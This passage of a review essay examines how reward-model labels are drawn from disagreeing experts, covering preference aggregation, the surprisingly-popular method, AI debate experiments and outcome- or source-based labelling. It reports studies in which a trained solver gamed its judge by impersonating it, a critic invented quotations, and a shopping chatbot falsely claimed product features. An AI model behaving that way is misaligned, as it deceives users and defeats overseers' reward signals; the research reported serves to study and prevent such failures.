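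The method also works poorly for small groups. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that a minority needed to supply about 20% of the ratings before it approached parity, because a reward model trained on few ratings is inaccurate. Their alternative learns what all the groups have in common from the full set of ratings, then uses each group's own ratings to learn how much weight that group gives each quality. Its win rate was up to 20% better than MaxMin's. This seems well suited to rival schools, since two groups of therapists will agree that an answer should be clear and shouldn't invent a drug dose, and the model can learn this from their combined ratings.

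*MPO* (2025) points out that training with several reward models also takes a lot of compute and can be unstable. A more basic difficulty is that a developer has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale, and the ratings alone don't determine how. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gaps between rewards, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it could change which group looks worst off.

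### Weighting experts by their reliability

One alternative is to estimate which experts are reliable and give them more weight. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) does this by learning a trust value for each expert along with the reward model. Experts who agree with the emerging rewards get a high value, and those who seem to choose at random get a value near zero. Those who consistently choose the opposite get a negative value, and the system learns from their choices in reverse.

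This method works well against saboteurs. In artificial tests where most experts were reliable, it found the right direction about 99% of the time, and it also improved the training of simulated robots. But the ratings alone don't show whether the majority or the dissenters are reliable. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reliable majority.

This rule is especially bad for a school that is right when the majority is wrong. Suppose a dissenting therapist agrees with the majority on 90% of ordinary comparisons and 10% of disputed ones. If a fifth of the comparisons are disputed, the therapist agrees with the majority 74% of the time and would get roughly half the weight of a colleague who agrees 90% of the time. If a developer collected only disputed comparisons, the therapist's trust value would turn negative, and each vote for the unorthodox answer would count as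 a vote for the orthodox one.

Hosseini and colleagues describe related methods for language models, including RE-PO and RGPO, which also estimate raters' reliability without information about who is right. Any method that infers reliability from agreement risks treating dissent as incompetence. To avoid this, a developer needs independent evidence of who is right.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

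*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a method that can select an informed minority's answer over the majority's without knowing in advance who is informed. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

Imagine asking 100 doctors in 2008 whether trials had shown that compression stockings prevent clots after a stroke. Sixty-five trust the guidelines and say yes. The other 35 know how few of the trials included stroke patients, and say no. The doctors who say yes expect 90% of their colleagues to agree with them. Those who say no know that their information is unusual, and expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is

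0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 80% = 86.5% saying yes

Only 65% of the doctors say yes. The other 35% say no, which is more than the 13.5% people predicted, so the method correctly selects "no" even though it is the minority answer.

The informed doctors stand out because they can predict the common mistake, while the others don't know there is anything to miss. Prelec and colleagues prove that the method selects the best answer the available evidence supports, provided that respondents are ideally rational and know how often people would give each answer if it were true or false. Across 490 questions, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The questions included 80 photographs of skin lesions judged by dermatologists and the prices of 90 artworks. Art professionals tended to guess low. For a work worth $100,000, an individual professional had about a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000,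 but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The method corrected for this by accepting the higher price when only about a quarter voted for it.

Results for forecasts are weaker. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested the method on American football, elections and basketball. Among people who did well on a test of football knowledge, it was right 60.2% of the time, against 59.0% for a majority vote. Among all participants, it did worse than the majority, at 51.4% against 53.9%. In the election study, it also did worse among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. A developer using the method should test its experts' knowledge rather than rely on their own ratings of it.

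The method can fail on expert panels. If nobody on the panel has the missing information, as with most doctors and pulse oximeters before 2020, the method has no informed minority to find. It also helps little when a dispute is well known. If 70% of therapists favour one school and everyone knows it, the predictions will match the votes and neither answer will be surprisingly popular.

The method can even select a fringe view. Suppose 4% of a panel of doctors believe that the measles vaccine causes autism, and the other 96% predict that only 1% of their colleagues do. Even if the believers predict 10%, the average prediction is about 1.4%, below the actual 4%, so the false belief is surprisingly popular. The mathematical guarantee doesn't apply here, because the doctors have misjudged what their colleagues think. It would be safer to use the method to find questions that need a second look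 than to let it set the labels.

A later variant, from *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020), carries the same risk. It gives more weight to people whose own estimate differs more from what they expect others to say. On 500 school science statements, the full version of the method scored 6.6 points higher than a simple average on a 100-point scale. But it gives more weight to anyone who knows their view is unusual, whether they have read the trials or are cranks. If 10 experts give a claim a 20% chance and expect others to say 80%, while 90 experts say 85% and expect 80%, the 10 dissenters together get more weight than the 90.

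### Which schools get a seat

Somebody has to decide which schools are competent enough to join the panel, and every method here depends on that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same problem in politics, where philosophers such as Estlund argue that citizens excluded from a decision are owed a justification. Nobody has a comparable right to train a language model, but the usual signs of competence can mislead here too. If one school controls a profession's exams and journals, choosing raters by their certificates and publications will select its members.

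A fairer approach is to decide which schools to include for each question. Therapists from several schools have a claim to rate answers about depression, but a school that rejects exposure therapy has a much weaker claim to rate answers about phobias. People from the same profession as the raters usually write the reviews of the evidence, so the developer should also consult statisticians or others with no stake in the dispute, and publish the reasons for leaving a school out.

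Without such a test, a diverse panel produces false balance, where a model presents a settled question as open. MaxMin's rule is especially vulnerable because it protects the worst-off group. Suppose mainstream doctors give 5 to an answer saying that the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism, and a group that rejects the evidence gives it 1. A second answer says that experts still disagree, and gets 2 from the doctors and 3 from the other group. The first answer has the higher average across the two groups, 3 to 2.5, but MaxMin selects the second, false answer because its lowest score is 2 rather than 1.

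That rule suits questions of taste or values, where a minority may deserve an answer it can accept. On a factual question, being outvoted doesn't make a group right or entitle it to a compromise. Developers could use rules that protect outvoted groups for matters such as tone and how to present a choice of treatments, but assess factual claims against the evidence.

Experts from rival schools may also have more in common than they think. The three psychiatrists with different ideas of good care had all trained in the same country. In the example at the start of this section, the errors of experts from different schools still correlated at 0.1. If that figure applied to every pair of schools, a panel drawn from unlimited schools would be only as accurate as ten independent experts, because its members would all share the errors of their profession.

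To reduce those errors, the developer must recruit from outside the profession. An engineer who tests pulse oximeters, or a nurse who has seen them give falsely normal readings, might question a reading that every doctor on the panel accepts. These recruits will know less medicine, so the developer should ask them about points they are likely to understand better than the doctors, and not have them vote on every answer.

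## Making experts argue, and checking labels against outcomes

A panel drawn from rival schools can still approve a weak answer if its members only vote, because nobody has to explain what is wrong with it. Researchers have tried making opponents argue before anyone assigns a label. They have also tried basing labels on things such as later events or the text of a cited source, rather than on approval.

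### From an argument to a label

The doctors of 1995 had to choose between an answer that recommended hormones for the heart and one that called the benefit unproven. An argument could decide the label in several ways:

- With an assigned critic, one rater has to attack the answer the panel favours, here the one recommending hormones. The other raters read the criticism before they vote, and their votes become the label.
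- In a debate, two experts or two language models each defend one answer, usually over several rounds. A judge reads both sides and picks a winner, which gets the higher reward.
- In an adversarial collaboration, the rivals first agree on what evidence would settle the matter, such as a randomised trial that counts heart attacks. A neutral arbiter looks for that evidence, and the label follows from it. Nobody had completed such a trial in 1995, so the answer calling the benefit unproven would have won.

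### Debate before judges with strong beliefs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results, which were mixed. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. Later debates did help when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. A 2024 study found that when the debaters had no such advantage over the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

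These experiments did little to account for what the judges already believed. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge 121 factual claims, for example about how well cloth masks work. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In another 448, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which had a 50% chance of being right. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the sessions.

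| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Single adviser | 63.4% → 55.9% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. They emphasise that its advantage over a single adviser was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, which could be chance), a difference that arose because the single adviser made mainstream judges worse. When judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept the right answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. A rater who reads one well-argued answer is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser, so hearing an opponent could prevent a good deal of harm.

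Debate was less effective at correcting confident mistakes. Among judges who were wrong and at least 70% confident, it changed a third of the answers. Experts are presumably often that confident about their profession's settled beliefs. The answer key came from scientific journal articles, so the experiment shows that debate can move people towards the published consensus, but not whether it would move experts away from a mistaken one. The researchers also tested debate on climate claims, but only with LLM judges.

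Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that such aircraft had never existed. Participants who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing.

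Combining several judges' votes helped. A majority vote after the debate was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by the judges' confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Discussing the debate with each other hardly changed the judges' accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). A developer could therefore have experts read the arguments and then vote separately, which is also cheaper than a meeting.

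### When the judge shares the mistake

Carro and colleagues' experiments with LLM judges show how debate can strengthen a shared belief. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief before it judged. Debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Telling a model to hold a belief is a poor substitute for years of professional training. The effect also depended on the model, since debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when it was given false beliefs.

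Discussion among similar judges also favoured the wrong side. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels with a mix of models and invented personal backgrounds, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Forcing three copies of the same model to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. An opponent's arguments in a debate may therefore be wasted if the judges all belong to one school of thought.

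In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe more precisely when a critic is useful. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, and a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic substantially improved the judge's verdicts, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference.

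The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. This pattern is plausible but not established, since there were only five pairings. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

By this standard, debate might have helped with the hormone question in 1995. A critic could have pointed out that women who took hormones tended to be healthier to begin with, and a judge could have checked this in the studies. Pulse oximeters are a harder case because doctors had no obvious reason to look for a problem. But years before 2020, small laboratory studies had reported larger errors in people with dark skin, and a critic told to search for reasons to distrust the device might have found those studies. Without them, the critic could only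 have said that nobody had checked, and the judge might reasonably have ignored that.

People's reports of whether an argument changed their minds are unreliable. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* discusses an experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two conflicting studies and reported that their views had become more extreme. Later researchers got the same reports, but when they measured attitudes directly, they found that the two sides had, if anything, moved closer together. A developer testing debate on experts should therefore record their verdicts before and after the debate, as Rahman's and Carro's teams did.

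### When the better arguer wins

A judge with no stake can still choose the side that argues more skilfully. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating an early impression, arguing by fallacy, using jargon or writing at greater length. The researchers sometimes gave the trick to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect.

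On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but each could have been due to chance. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one LLM judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. Only 30% of participants whose debate contained a trick correctly identified the side using it.

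Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the whole gap, because there were only four stories and the truthful side's position never varied within a story. Some of the gap may exist because two stories were easier. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Asking expert judges to identify the evidence behind their choice might therefore help, though nobody has tested whether asking improves accuracy.

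Training can make critics more manipulative. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning more reward without doing better work.) The weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and in the debate version a critic's reward was the remaining share.

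Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy eventually fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the true answers.

The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It raised real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. A medical critic rewarded for changing votes would have a similar incentive to exaggerate every doubt about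 a sound vaccine. It would be safer to reward critics for objections that a third person can confirm, and to let them report that they found no serious fault.

### Dissent by conviction and by appointment

Human critics may also be less effective when everyone knows they are playing a role. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case, and learned that two others shared her preference for a low sum. Another member argued for a high one, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were scripted and identical in both cases, but the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed.

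In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) measured how many solutions people produced and how good they were. They also varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion, which in one version matched the assigned role. Sincere dissent still worked better. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth attributes this to people being unable to argue properly with someone who is pretending. She also says that a real challenge frees others to think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong.

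*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Real disagreement among the members did more than appointing a devil's advocate to reduce groups' tendency to look for information that supports the option they already prefer.

Some evidence favours appointed critics. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which people argue for a rival plan, but took longer. The study compared two kinds of staged dissent, so it doesn't show how either compares with a sincere dissenter.

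The scripted experiment suggests a simple improvement, which is to show raters unsigned critiques. Since the arguments were identical, the loss came from knowing that the dissent was staged, and raters wouldn't know that about an unsigned critique. But the script also guaranteed that the devil's advocate argued as well as the sincere dissenter. A cardiologist told to attack a treatment she trusts might write a much weaker critique than a colleague who doubts it.

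*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that language models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured, although their arguments against those positions scored higher for quality in direct comparisons. When models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one the judge seemed to prefer rather than the one they favoured themselves. If a model absorbed a profession's view during pre-training, a debate between two copies may favour that view from the start. If the copies can choose their sides, both may end up defending the panel's opinion.

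The best critic is therefore someone from a rival school who already rejects the answer. If no such critic is available because the whole profession shares an assumption, it is still worth appointing someone to argue against it.

### Agreeing on the evidence first

Sincere opponents can argue indefinitely if each side decides afterwards what the evidence means. *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom* shows how an adversarial collaboration prevents this. Researchers who had published a disputed study of student attitudes worked with two of their critics and an impartial referee. They publicly registered four hypotheses on which the two sides made competing predictions. The original researchers also stated in advance that they would regard 20% support for restrictions as a problem. The collaborators admit that this figure was somewhat arbitrary, but neither side could change it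 after seeing the results.

Scholars in such projects seldom adopt their opponent's view. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said that the results supported the opponent's view more than their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough.

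More often, the scholars learned under what conditions each theory held. One team found that its own analytical choice had caused part of the contradiction. Most participants thought the work was better than their usual research, and 27 would do it again, nine of them with reservations. These reports probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

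For labelling, it hardly matters that the rivals remain unconvinced. Two schools of therapists could agree to judge treatments by recovery a year later, and an arbiter could label answers by that standard. These collaborations take more effort than ordinary projects, so a developer could run only a few, but a single agreement about depression could guide the labels on thousands of answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems, which reduce a dispute to simpler points that a weaker judge can check.

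### Waiting for the outcome

Labels can sometimes come from outcomes instead of a judge's approval. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing the shopper and rating the advice. When the simulated shopper rated the advice straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had a feature they lacked. Satisfaction and real value both rose when the shopper saw how the purchase turned out before rating the advice.

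A developer can't usually wait years to label an answer, so the researchers had a model simulate the outcomes. They show that this can work even if the simulator is imperfect, as long as the advice can't influence its predictions, because overselling then earns no extra reward. But a simulator can repeat the profession's mistakes. In 1995, one trained on medical journals would probably have predicted that hormones protected women's hearts.

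Labels based on outcomes could have misled the developer in the same way. Healthier women were more likely to take hormones, so labels based on who later developed heart disease would have rewarded the wrong answer. A fair comparison requires random assignment and usually many patients. If one treatment for depression helps 55% of patients and another helps 50%, a trial needs about 1,560 patients per treatment for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

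The table gives rough waiting times for some professional questions.

| Question | Possible check | Typical wait | How orthodoxy could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this program work? | Run it against tests | Seconds to hours | The test writers decide what counts as working |
| Is this proof valid? | Use a proof-checking program | Minutes, once someone has formalised it | Hardly at all, if the formal statement is right |
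| Does this case support the legal point? | Read the judgment | Minutes to hours | Someone chooses which authorities count |
| Is this mole cancerous? | Examine tissue | Days to weeks | Pathologists share criteria for borderline cases |
| Will inflation rise next year? | Wait for official figures | About a year | Someone chooses the price index |
| Does this scientific finding hold up? | Repeat the study | Months to years | The profession chooses which findings to repeat |
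| Does this therapy relieve depression? | Run a randomised trial | Years | A school may choose a scale that suits its methods |

The choice of outcome matters even in a perfect trial. Cognitive behavioural therapy aims to change negative thoughts, so a questionnaire about such thoughts may favour it over a therapy that works mainly on relationships. Hormone pills improved women's cholesterol, so a panel that used cholesterol as the outcome would have rewarded the advice to take them. Rival schools should agree on the measure before anyone sees the results.

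### Checking answers against their sources

A quicker check is whether an answer follows from the sources the model was given. Franzone, Noël and colleagues did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), using 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each question came with passages from a legal reference work, but only some sets included the passage needed to answer. Four language models answered each question, and an LLM judge labelled the results.

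When the needed passage was missing, the rule ranked an answer that stated this above one that attempted a reply. When the passage was present, the rule ranked answers first by whether they attempted a reply, then by whether the passages supported them. Correctness counted only if the answers tied on both, and completeness came last. This produced 1,220 labelled pairs.

The best reward model based on Ministral-8B, a small open model, chose the preferred answer 84.9% of the time, up from 59.3% before training. Adding the original legal pairs to a general collection had produced only 66.0% accuracy. Most of the extra improvement came after the researchers rewrote answers so that length no longer indicated which was better. On questions about American housing law, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. On American bar exam questions, it rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, a gain that could be due to chance.

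Legal experts wrote the questions and reference answers, but none checked the labels on the models' answers. The study also didn't test whether the reward models could train a better legal assistant, only whether they chose well between answers.

This method could reduce one form of orthodoxy flattery, because an answer loses if it claims more than its sources support. But it could worsen another form, because support counts before correctness. A wrong answer supported by the passages would beat an unsupported correct one. If a medical version had been built in 1995 with a library of guidelines recommending hormones, the cautious answer could have lost for lacking support.

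Conforming to an official source is less of a fault in law than in medicine, because legal questions are often about what the courts accept. For medical questions, a developer could let experts from rival schools of thought nominate sources before anyone sees the answers, then mark down answers that cite only one side when good sources conflict.
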